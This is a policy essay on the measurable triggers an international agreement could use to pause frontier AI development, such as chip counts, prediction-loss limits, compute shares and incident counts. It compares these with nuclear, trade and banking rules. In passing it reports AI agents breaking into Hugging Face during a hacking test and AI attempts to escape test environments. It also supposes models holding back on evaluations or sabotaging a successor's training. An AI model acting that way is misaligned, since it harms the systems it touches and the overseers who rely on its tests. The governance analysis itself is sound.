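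Inspectors at a monitored facility already know how many chips it has, but they need to know what the chips are doing. Mainly, they need to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for its users). MIRI would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access and later develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips. The technical body could also limit how fast the chips exchange data, since large training runs depend on fast exchange much more than most inference does. A facility that could not prove what its chips were doing would have to close.

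MIRI's limit accounts for faster chips by counting in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the capacity of an H100 counts as two. It does not account for better algorithms, so the AI capability that 16 chips can produce rises at the same rate as in the table above. Drafters also need to define "equivalent", because two chips can match in arithmetic speed but differ widely in memory or in how fast they exchange data with other chips. A manufacturer could also design a chip to score low on whichever figure the treaty used.

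An undeclared data center full of chips is some of the strongest evidence that a rival is cheating, because nobody has to interpret a benchmark and the owner can't easily blame a testing error. It still doesn't prove that dangerous training took place, since the same chips can run chatbots or simulate the weather. An agreement could therefore require an inspection when undeclared chips exceed a set number, and impose a heavier consequence only if the owner refuses the inspection.

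### Prediction loss

Compute and chips measure what goes into a model, so they miss improvements in method. Pachocki proposes measuring the pretrained model itself, by its log-perplexity (also called prediction loss). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

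OpenAI ran this test on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the score fell. The middle column below shows each score converted back into a geometric mean probability.

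| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

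The last row is an extrapolation. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also stresses that the earlier ones were hard to foresee. A limit at 0.70 would therefore rest on a pattern of past surprises, with no identified danger at that score. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that the 0.76 model made a leap in mathematics but doubts that the lower loss explains all of it, because the models were improving in many other ways at the same time.

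A loss limit has one clear advantage over the AI research thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Pachocki argues that it works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. Under Anthropic's threshold, the parties would have to argue about how much of the improvement came from automation, whereas with a loss limit they would only need to read the score. Testers can also score a model at intervals during pretraining, so a developer could see the limit approaching and stop in time.

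Pachocki admits four weaknesses of loss as a measure, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. The most serious for a trigger is that loss doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do but leaves its pretraining loss unchanged. On thezvi's reading of the chart, for example, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, while GPT-4.5, a larger model, had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. A limit set between these two loss levels would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, along with nearly all the progress OpenAI made on reasoning models in those years.

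The second weakness is that loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. The third is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model can reach. No model can predict a text perfectly, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would then remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what remained. Pachocki expects smaller gains in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as models near the floor, so limits set at equal intervals of loss would allow larger and larger steps in ability.

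The sharpest objection concerned the remaining weakness, that companies' scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. The score is an average per token, so splitting text into more tokens lowers the score for the same quality of prediction.

Two hypothetical models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The first splits the text into 1,300 tokens, so its loss per token is 1,000 / 1,300, or 0.77. The second splits it into 1,700 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.59. If an agreement required companies to stop when loss per token fell below 0.70, the second model's developer would have to stop and the first's could carry on, although neither model is better.

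The remedy is to divide by something that doesn't depend on the model. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested bits per byte, the unit in which computers store text. If the text in the example is 5,000 bytes long, both models score 0.2 nats, or 0.29 bits, per byte. The limit, a score of 0.70 over 1,300 tokens, is 910 nats in total, or 0.26 bits per byte, so neither model has gone below it. Several OpenAI staff replied to Davidmanheim that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim answered that people seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave it to their rivals to explain why the rule is unfair.

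Even when models are scored per byte, the result depends on the text chosen. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's only because OpenAI let it use the same test data and both companies split text in the same way. MAI-2 scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this access a special case. A shared test made only of code would favour companies that train on a lot of code, and it would reveal little about a model that was mediocre at programming but alarmingly good at biology. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts that but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small.

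A developer under a loss limit would have an unusual incentive to make its official score look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the company cares about. One way would be to leave anything resembling the test out of the training data. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures are easier to game, but he agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known test would be trivial. An outside body could keep the test text secret and replace it regularly, but it would then need access to each company's base model, and the companies would have to accept a score they could not reproduce.

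On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, without endorsing the limit. Like OpenAI's, the curve falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete scheme would have to make up for, and he emphasises that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. With both companies' curves public, outsiders can at least compare how fast each company is improving, even if they can't yet put the two curves on one scale.

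The natural fix is to pair a loss limit with a limit on post-training compute, as MIRI does with its FLOP limits. Neither limit would detect an improvement in post-training methods that used no extra compute, but Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a measure that would.

### Shares of compute and the age of models

Stein-Perlman's broader complaint also applies to compute limits. If a rule restricts only the models that companies train, their researchers keep finding better methods, and unused progress accumulates. A rival who stole those methods could suddenly move ahead, and the pause would probably end. He would restrict AI research itself. The AI Futures Project also tries to do this in four options for US regulation, published a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Three use quantities that an auditor could find in a company's records, and the fourth is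 the cap on estimated risk.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use their chips only for external inference, meaning running existing models for outside customers, or leave them idle. The rule is easy to check because almost any other use of the chips breaks it. The project identifies two gaps in this rule. Companies could generate training data in advance and save it for later, and their human researchers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

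The next option replaces the pause with minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for external inference and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave only about 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a trusted employee would check the allocation, although the project thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

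Companies have an obvious way around each share. A company could sell inference to a friendly firm that used it to produce training data and sent the data back, so the project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Safety research is harder to police because much of it also makes models more capable, and the company knows far better than any regulator which research does. The project would make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, so a company that hid capability research there would pay for it in full and help all its competitors. Full publication could also push researchers to avoid their most advanced systems for fear of giving away secrets, which would make the safety work less useful. The project would therefore start the safety share at about 5 per cent, allow some redactions, and raise the share to 25 per cent once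 the rules worked.

A fixed percentage of a company's computing power represents a growing amount, because the total grows. If the total triples each year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, then after two years 5 per cent of it equals 45 per cent of the original total. Each chip also does more by then because algorithms have improved. The AI Futures Project makes a similar criticism based on its own modelling. A constant share provides most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but extra time matters most later, when progress is faster and mistakes are more dangerous.

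The project's nine-month rule, which keeps the newest models out of AI research, works better here. It has little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one, but it is a large handicap when progress is fast. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development might therefore accept the rule, since they expect it to have little effect. The rule would also give the public a model before the company could use it for AI research, and delay the point at which a model could sabotage the training of its successor.

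Auditors would have more trouble judging whether a model is doing or assisting AI research. For example, an engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in a data-processing script might or might not be using it for AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to draw the line with practice. It would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, unless the exemptions become a way around the rule. Drafters should also define "finished training". If a company can give an old model further post-training without restarting the nine-month period, the period will soon have little effect.

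These indicators depend on people inside the company, so they suit a national law better than a treaty. The project expects the US and China would demand much more access from each other, perhaps including devices that record traffic on a data centre's network. They would also have to deal with undeclared chips. A long pause would also be risky, because companies would go on accumulating computing power that they could not use for development. If the agreement then collapsed, they could use all of it at once and progress would be very fast.

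### Incident counts

An incident is something that has already gone wrong, such as a model breaking into a computer system without permission. Incidents are closer to the danger than any chip count, and the victim can sometimes confirm them. The AI Futures Project would like companies to publish the details of incidents or share them with outside assessors. It gives the example of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

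METR's investigation of that event found that about 700 agents took part, so a clause that counts incidents needs a rule for whether this was one incident or 700. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A clause that relied on the developer's reports would therefore have taken effect late even if the developer had reported honestly.

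Small counts also vary a lot by chance. Suppose a company's systems cause an average of two serious incidents a year, each independent of the others, and five in one year triggers a pause. The company would reach five by chance in about one year out of 20. If its systems became twice as dangerous and averaged four incidents a year, it would still stay below five in more than six years out of ten.

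The total number of incidents also rises with use. A company with 10 incidents in 10 million agent sessions has half the incident rate of one with two incidents in 1 million, yet its count is five times as high. A rate per session corrects for this, but the parties then need an audited number of sessions and an agreed definition of a session.

The strongest argument against waiting for incidents is that the first one may be too serious to recover from. The AI Futures Project argues more generally that assessing risk after the event cannot work when a single failure is irreversible. Counting near misses, such as when a company's monitoring software blocks an AI's attempt to escape a test environment, would avoid this problem. Near misses happen more often than disasters, so they give a steadier count and an earlier warning. However, usually only the company can see them, and a company with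 good monitoring will record more of them than a careless one. A clause that paused development above a certain number of near misses would therefore give developers a reason to stop looking for them, unless an auditor checked the monitoring as well as the count.

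## What arms control, trade and banking rules use as triggers

Negotiators in other fields have mostly preferred quantities that inspectors or clerks can count, and have then calculated how those quantities relate to a danger. Nuclear inspectors count kilograms, customs officers count tonnes of beef, and bank regulators compare lending with national income. Reaching some of these numbers directly changes a party's rights or duties. Others are standing limits, and a breach allows the other parties to act.

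### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. A significant quantity contains 25 kg of uranium-235 if the uranium is enriched to 20 per cent or more, and 75 kg if it is enriched to less than 20 per cent. The figures allow for material lost in manufacturing.

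The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for the same materials inside used reactor fuel, and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to be able to notice a diversion within roughly that time, so they check the most usable material most often. A significant quantity determines how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect, but it doesn't change any state's duties by itself.

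OpenAI used almost the same words when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, but the IAEA attached the phrase to a number long before any particular state came under suspicion. That number is open to challenge. Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025) reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* refers to a proposal to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg.

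The IAEA has nevertheless kept its uranium figures since 1980. Moore explains that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is short of money, so any change becomes a political fight. He also accepts the risk that, if the numbers stay the same, a state might divert enough material for a weapon without the inspectors noticing. A shared number can evidently stay in use for decades after experts begin to doubt it.

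### How the Iran deal turned a year into kilograms

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, limited Iran's means of making weapons material. Iran agreed to keep no more than 5,060 of its basic IR-1 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) installed at its Natanz plant for 10 years. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kg of uranium gas at that level.

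These limits came from a target for breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), US negotiators had instructions to raise it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more.

*Coming Up Short*, a newsletter post, uses a deliberately crude model of uranium enrichment, measured in separative work units (SWU). An IR-1 centrifuge does about one SWU a year. In this model, a bomb needs 25 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, and making that takes about 1,000 kg of uranium at 3.67 per cent and 1,000 SWU of further work. Making the 1,000 kg from natural uranium takes 4,700 SWU, or 4.7 SWU per kilogram.

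The whole route therefore takes 5,700 SWU, and Iran would have done 82 per cent of the work by the time it reached 3.67 per cent enrichment. This explains why the negotiators capped a material that nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it further. Starting with a 300 kg stock saves 1,410 SWU and leaves 4,290 SWU, which 5,000 centrifuges would complete in 10.3 months.

The table repeats the sum for other limits, with the number of centrifuges held constant.

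| Stock at 3.67% | IR-1 centrifuges | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg or more | 10,000 | 1.2 months |
| 300 kg (the deal) | 5,000 | 10.3 months |
| 500 kg | 3,900 | 10.3 months |
| None | 5,000 | 13.7 months |

The first row resembles Iran's position before the talks, when it had more than 10,000 IR-1s running and enough low-enriched uranium for about half a dozen bombs, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. The third row shows the kind of trade that Defense One describes, in which Iran could have kept more uranium if it gave up more centrifuges, and the other powers would have had the same margin. Because the target was an amount of time, both sides could bargain over how to meet it.

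Iran would install more centrifuges as it went along, which the post assumes would cut the total to about nine months. But it would also have to rearrange the machines for the higher enrichment level, which takes time. With both corrections, the model's estimate is closer to a year.

The answer depends heavily on how much uranium a bomb is assumed to need. JINSA (2022), an advocacy think tank in Washington, assumes at least 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. The IAEA's figure of 25 kg of uranium-235 is equivalent to about 28 kg of uranium at that enrichment. With the deal's limits and no new centrifuges, the simple model gives 7.6 months for the smaller amount and 11.9 months for the larger. An agreement on "one year" therefore settles little unless the parties also agree on the amount of uranium.

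JINSA thinks that if breakout time is under two months, the US and its partners might not detect a rush to build a bomb in time to respond effectively. A year would give inspectors time to report and governments time to argue about the report and act, for example by restoring the sanctions the deal had lifted.

The measure also left out several factors. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, it ends when Iran has enough uranium gas for one bomb. Building the weapon would take several more months or longer, and a state would be unlikely to break out for a single untested bomb, so the true margin is longer. But the association reports that US intelligence thought Iran more likely to use secret sites, which the calculation does not cover.

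The Iran nuclear deal addressed the risk of secret sites by having the IAEA monitor Iran's production of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its centrifuge rotors and bellows for 20. A hidden plant would have needed ore and centrifuges, so inspectors would have had a chance of noticing missing supplies even if they never found the plant.

The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that the margin would shrink to four months by year 13, because the deal let Iran bring in better centrifuges. The Arms Control Association had expected the limits in years 11 to 13 to hold Iran's enrichment capacity constant. The institute had since seen Iran's unpublished long-term plan, so its estimate probably deserves more weight.

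Iran's technical advances since the US left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 have further reduced its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. *Coming Up Short* assumes that Iran can now install six cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) a month instead of two, with machines about six times as productive. If so, the 2015 limits would give a breakout time of only four to five months, and even a ban on all centrifuges and all enriched uranium would give six or seven. These estimates depend on Iran having enough centrifuges in storage or the capacity to build them. Outsiders have not been able to check this since IAEA monitoring of centrifuge manufacturing largely ended in 2021.

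### A surge in farm imports

Article 5 of the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s *Agreement on Agriculture* is a true trigger clause, and one of the most mechanical in use. It is an escape clause that lets a country charge an extra duty on a farm product above the tariff it has promised. The country only has to show that a numerical threshold has been met, whereas the general trade safeguard requires proof that imports are seriously injuring domestic producers.

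A country can use either the volume of imports or their price as the trigger, but not both at once for the same product. To calculate the volume trigger, the country multiplies its average imports over the previous three years by a percentage that depends on imports' share of its consumption: 125 per cent if the share is 10 per cent or less, 110 per cent if it is between 10 and 30, and 105 per cent above that. It then adds the latest yearly change in consumption. The result can't fall below 105 per cent of average imports.

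If a country has imported an average of 100,000 tonnes of a product and consumes 500,000 tonnes, its import share is 20 per cent and the starting figure is 110 per cent of average imports, or 110,000 tonnes. If consumption rose by 3,000 tonnes last year, the trigger is 113,000 tonnes. Once imports pass that amount, the country may add up to a third of the normal duty until the end of the year, so a 30 per cent duty could rise to 40 per cent.

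Under the price trigger, customs officers compare the price of each shipment with the product's average import price from 1986 to 1988. If that average was $100 and a shipment arrives at $70, the shortfall is 30 per cent. The first 10 percentage points carry no extra duty, and the extra duty is 30 per cent of the remaining $20, or $6. Larger shortfalls attract higher rates, but the duty never makes up the whole difference. Customs officers still use these 1980s prices, and a fixed number written into an AI agreement could likewise remain in use long after it is out of date.

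Governments accepted such a loose trigger as part of a bargain in the negotiations that created the WTO. They converted import quotas and similar barriers into tariffs, and in return they could reserve the right to use the safeguard on products marked in their schedules. The extra duty is also small and expires automatically, goods already on the way under an earlier contract are exempt from the volume-based duty, and the figures come from customs records. The Foreign Agricultural Service's *WTO Agricultural Quantity-Based Safeguard Trigger Levels*, for instance, put the American trigger for beef in 2024 at 372,197 tonnes, so exporters could know the threshold in advance.

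*Tariff Implementation Issues* (2021), a US submission to the WTO, reviewed how countries had used the clause. Of the 33 members that held the right to use it, eight did so between 2009 and 2018. They took 375 actions under the volume trigger, and in at least 21 per cent of them imports had fallen from the year before.

Such false alarms follow from the formula. Suppose a country imports 100, 100 and 160 thousand tonnes in three successive years. The average is 120, so a 125 per cent trigger is 150. If 155 thousand tonnes arrive in the fourth year, imports have fallen, but the country may still charge the extra duty. A fall in consumption can also cause a false alarm by lowering the trigger. These errors cost an importer some money, which governments have evidently been willing to tolerate. Wrongly halting a large training run would cost far more, so a formula this loose suits milder consequences,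 such as an inspection or a short reporting duty.

Even simple records arrived late or changed. Members sent only 10 per cent of the required annual reports on time, and Japan alone met the deadline every year. Costa Rica reported its rice consumption in 2015 as about 474 tonnes in one notice and 500 in the next. Other countries could see the change because members using the volume trigger must show their calculations, and the WTO's *Special Agricultural Safeguards (SSG) Actions* (2013) data set includes the import and consumption figures behind them.

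Developing countries have wanted a similar safeguard for two decades. A 2006 reference paper for WTO negotiators described proposals modelled on Article 5, with a price or a quantity as the trigger. The 2026 ministerial conference produced nothing useful on agriculture, according to Ranja Sengupta in the magazine Third World Resurgence. A working formula was available throughout, but the countries that would bear the burden of the new safeguard had less reason to accept it than they had to accept Article 5 in the original bargain.

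### Bank lending and the Basel buffer

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on common standards, added a countercyclical buffer to its Basel III rules. Under it, banks build up extra capital during a lending boom and can draw on it in the bust.

The indicator is the credit-to-GDP gap. A regulator divides the country's private-sector credit by its annual GDP and subtracts the ratio's long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and 2.5 per cent of banks' risk-weighted assets if the gap is 10 points or more. It rises in a straight line in between, so a gap of 6 points gives 1.25 per cent. Statistical offices already collected the data, and economists had found that credit well above its trend often preceded banking crises.

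The guide was also easy to agree on because it doesn't bind anyone. Regulators calculate it and then use their own judgment to set the buffer. They normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase, but a cut applies immediately.

Hong Kong had a large gap and raised its buffer in steps to 2.5 per cent by 2019, but other regulators have departed from the guide in both directions. China's gap was far above 10 points in 2016, yet its regulators did not create a buffer until 2020, and they set it at zero. In 2017 Britain decided to raise its buffer to 1 per cent although its gap was well below zero.

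Britain had good reason to depart from the number, because the boom before 2008 had pushed the trend so high that ordinary lending looked low beside it for years afterwards. An AI trigger that compares progress with its recent trend could go wrong in the same way, since a long acceleration would gradually raise the trend. But the discretion that let Britain correct a misleading number also let China disregard a warning, and two rivals in an AI agreement would each suspect the other of ignoring warnings.

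### Tons and gun calibres

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the US, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Most other warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches. These were standing limits, not trigger clauses. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the treaty relevant to AI because it set numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet developed.

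Size and gun calibre were proxies for a ship's fighting power, and every navy already recorded them. Battleships also took years to build, in yards that foreign attachés could watch. The parties still had to agree on how to measure tonnage, and they chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without its fuel or reserve boiler water. A designer could therefore add fuel capacity, and so range, without the extra fuel counting against the limit.

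Navies that had been content with smaller cruisers soon built new ones up to the 10,000-ton limit, with 8-inch guns. Several Japanese and Italian ships weighed well over the limit, and the treaty provided for no inspectors to weigh them. The treaty also defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan planned the Ryujo below that size to keep it from counting toward Japan's carrier allowance.

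A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, counted small carriers and set separate tonnage allowances for cruisers according to gun size. Japan then built the Mogami class with 6.1-inch gun turrets that it could replace with 8-inch ones, which it did in 1939. By then the limits no longer bound Japan, because it had given notice in 1934 and the Washington treaty had ended in 1936.

Finke still considers the treaty a relative success, although he notes that several parties violated its spirit or broke it outright. Like the builders, engineers under a numerical limit put their effort into whatever it doesn't cover. An AI developer under a limit on prediction loss would focus on post-training.

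### A breakout time for AI

Some advocates of an AI pause want to copy the Iran deal's method. One proposal, published in September 2026, would have the parties limit models and chip holdings so that a determined, well-funded cheater would need two to three years to get from permitted to dangerous AI. If that estimate proved badly wrong, a year might still remain. As with uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, a model that is harmless in itself may already represent most of the work needed to make a dangerous one.

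The calculation works for AI in principle. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train with the methods known at signing, and a cheating state has hidden 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed. The training run would take about 231 days. For it to take at least a year, the state could have no more than about 6,300 hidden chips. Inspectors would then know how large a hidden cluster they must be able to find, just as the IAEA uses significant quantities to decide how much diverted nuclear material it must be able to detect. Rough estimates of a rival's total chips would become a concrete test of whether the inspections were good enough.

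The weak point is the 10^26 figure, which is only a guess. If the true figure were ten times lower, the same hidden chips would need 23 days; if it were ten times higher, they would need more than six years. The disputes about uranium are smaller. Assuming 28 kg for a bomb instead of 20 kg moved the Iranian margin from 7.6 to 11.9 months, and both sides accepted the physics behind the calculation. AI has no agreed critical quantity, and the parties could not test for one without building the kind of system they fear.

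Better methods would also shrink the margin much faster than better centrifuges did. The Iranian margin fell from about a year to four or five months over roughly a decade. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and 6,300 hidden chips gave a year's margin at signing, about 700 would give the same margin two years later. Inspectors would have to be able to find a hidden stock one-ninth the size, or the parties would have to keep lowering the limits on everything else. A cheater's failed runs and experiments would add time, but permitted models that speed up research would offset some of it.

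The largest difference between enriched uranium and AI models is that models can be copied. Under the Iran deal, Iran had to sell its surplus enriched uranium abroad or dilute it to its natural level, and getting the material back would have meant repeating all the enrichment work. A trained model is a file, so deleting it helps only if no copy exists elsewhere. A state that steals a dangerous model has a breakout time of roughly zero, however few chips it owns. Estimates of breakout time for AI should therefore start from the best model a cheater could plausibly steal or download, and the agreement needs security rules for more capable models.

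The comparison works much better for chips. Advanced chips come from fewer suppliers than centrifuge parts do, so a treaty body would be able to monitor new chips better than the IAEA could monitor new centrifuges.

Building data centres also adds some delay. Finke cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A state without a suitable site would need at least some of that time however good its algorithms were, though better algorithms would let it use a smaller site, which it could build faster.

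Finke would give accuracy more weight than verifiability when the parties choose the conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. He assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and would then accept harder judgments to get the answer right. The older agreements mostly accepted a cruder number that everyone could check. Such a number seems safer for starting a pause, since a reluctant rival can dispute a judgment more easily than a count of chips. An AI breakout time could still help the parties decide how low to set the number and how often to revise it.

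## Setting the standard of evidence and the burden of proof

After the parties agree on an indicator, they still have to decide what happens when the evidence about a particular model is mixed. They do this by setting a standard of evidence (how sure the decider must be) and a burden of proof (who loses if the decider isn't that sure).

Suppose a regulator may stop a training run only after showing that the model is probably dangerous. If the evidence is thin, the run goes ahead. If the developer may proceed only after showing that the model is probably safe, the same thin evidence stops the run. Both rules use the standard "probably", so the outcomes differ only because of who bears the burden of proof. The burden also affects how much evidence is produced, since a developer that may proceed when evidence is thin has little reason to help gather more.

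### A cost rule

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, meaning a pause on a model that was safe, and L the cost of a missed danger. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, pausing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because the pause is a mistake only if the model was safe. Continuing has an expected cost of p × L. Pausing is therefore cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

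p > C / (C + L).

A justified pause also costs something, so L should be the harm minus the cost of the pause that would have prevented it.

A decider who wants to minimise expected harm should use "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil courts, only if a missed danger is as harmful as a needless pause. If a missed danger is ten times as harmful, the decider should pause when the probability of danger exceeds about 9 per cent, and if it is 99 times as harmful, when the probability exceeds 1 per cent.

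### One test, two results

In a hypothetical class of 1,000 new models, 5 per cent, or 50, are dangerous. The agreed test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones, so it flags 40 dangerous models and 95 of the 950 safe ones. A model with a positive result therefore has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30 per cent. Among the 865 models with negative results, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.2 per cent.

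| Rule | No test yet (5%) | Negative result (1.2%) | Positive result (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if danger is more likely than not | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Pause if the risk is above 9% | Continue | Continue | Pause |
| Pause unless the developer shows a risk below 1% | Pause | Pause | Pause |

The test result affects the decision to pause only under the middle rule. With this test, "more likely than not" means never pausing and "below 1 per cent" means always pausing, though the first may sound moderate and the second merely careful. The parties would have no reason to run the test under the top or bottom rule.

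The cost rule also gives the range in which the test is useful. A positive result justifies a pause if a missed danger is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless pause, and a negative result justifies continuing if a missed danger is less than about 86 times as bad. Anyone who puts the ratio outside that range should make the same decision whatever the test finds.

A worse test matters over a narrower range of ratios. If models hold back, or testers don't try hard enough, it might catch only 40 per cent of the dangerous models. A negative result would then lower the risk only from 5 to 3.4 per cent, and a positive result would raise it only to 17 per cent. The test would matter only if the ratio were between about 5 and 29.

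Adding tests makes false alarms more likely. If a safe model faces ten independent tests, for example one in each of ten areas of danger, and each test wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. A clause that required a pause after any positive result would pause about two in three safe models. Requiring a second, independent positive in the same area would cut that share to about 10 per cent, but each pair of tests would catch only 64 per cent of the dangerous models in its area.

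All of these figures depend on the 5 per cent starting point, which real parties would dispute. A positive result means a risk of 7.5 per cent if the starting point is 1 per cent, and 67 per cent if it is 20 per cent. A clause that refers to a probability would reopen this dispute for every model. Drafters would do better to use the cost rule during negotiations and then write the clause in terms of test results, so that an inspector only needs to know whether the model passed.

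### Disagreements about cost

Parties who seem to disagree about evidence may instead disagree about C and L. A country with a lead has more to lose from a needless pause than one that is behind, so the leading country will want a higher standard of evidence even if both interpret the test the same way.

A common rule can reduce the harm a needless pause does to a developer. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive harm from its September pause as a reason for shared standards. Suppose a missed danger does 20 units of harm, and a needless pause does a developer 10 units of harm if it stops alone but only 4 if its rivals stop too. The developer should pause when the risk of danger exceeds 33 per cent if it would stop alone, or 17 per cent if the rule binds everyone. In the example, a positive result puts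 the risk at 30 per cent, so on the same evidence the developer would carry on if alone and stop under the common rule.

Even if the danger is human extinction and L is enormous, the threshold need not fall almost to zero, and the decider should not always pause, because C may be enormous too. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states is that a pause can also lead to catastrophe, because a less careful rival may get there first. Suppose a pause would add two percentage points to the chance that a rival causes the same disaster. C is then 2 per cent of L, and the threshold is about 2 per cent however large L is. The case for pausing therefore depends on how much a pause adds to the danger from rivals, which is a narrower question than how bad extinction would be. A clause that binds the rivals reduces this added danger and so lowers the threshold.

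### How trade law and the EU set the burden

The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards puts the burden of proof on the country that wants to depart from a trade commitment. Unlike the farm safeguard in Article 5 of the Agreement on Agriculture, it requires more than a count of imports. The country must hold a public investigation and show that its industry is suffering "serious injury", defined as a "significant overall impairment", or that such injury is clearly imminent. Investigators must consider measurable factors, including sales, production, profits and jobs, and show that increased imports caused the injury, without counting harm from other causes.

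Causes are hard to separate. In 2001 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against US restrictions on lamb imports because US investigators had not adequately distinguished the effects of imports from those of other factors, including the end of a wool subsidy.

This would work poorly for a pause clause, because serious injury from AI might be irreversible and a developer could argue for months about whether its model had caused it. It suits an escape clause better. A country that wanted to leave a pause because a rival had cheated would have to show that the cheating happened, which would take more than a rumour of a hidden data centre, and that it had seriously weakened the country's position.

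The WTO's agreement on health measures, which covers import restrictions that protect people, animals or plants, normally requires scientific evidence too. But under Article 5.7, if the "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", a country may act provisionally on the "available pertinent information". It must then look for the missing evidence and review its measure "within a reasonable period of time".

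The cost rule explains why a provisional measure can start on weaker evidence. If a missed danger does ten times as much harm as a full pause, the threshold for a full pause is 9 per cent. If a pause a tenth as long does a tenth as much harm, and leaves enough time to find the danger, its threshold is about 1 per cent. An untested model in the example has a 5 per cent risk, so it should wait briefly for its test but should not face a full pause.

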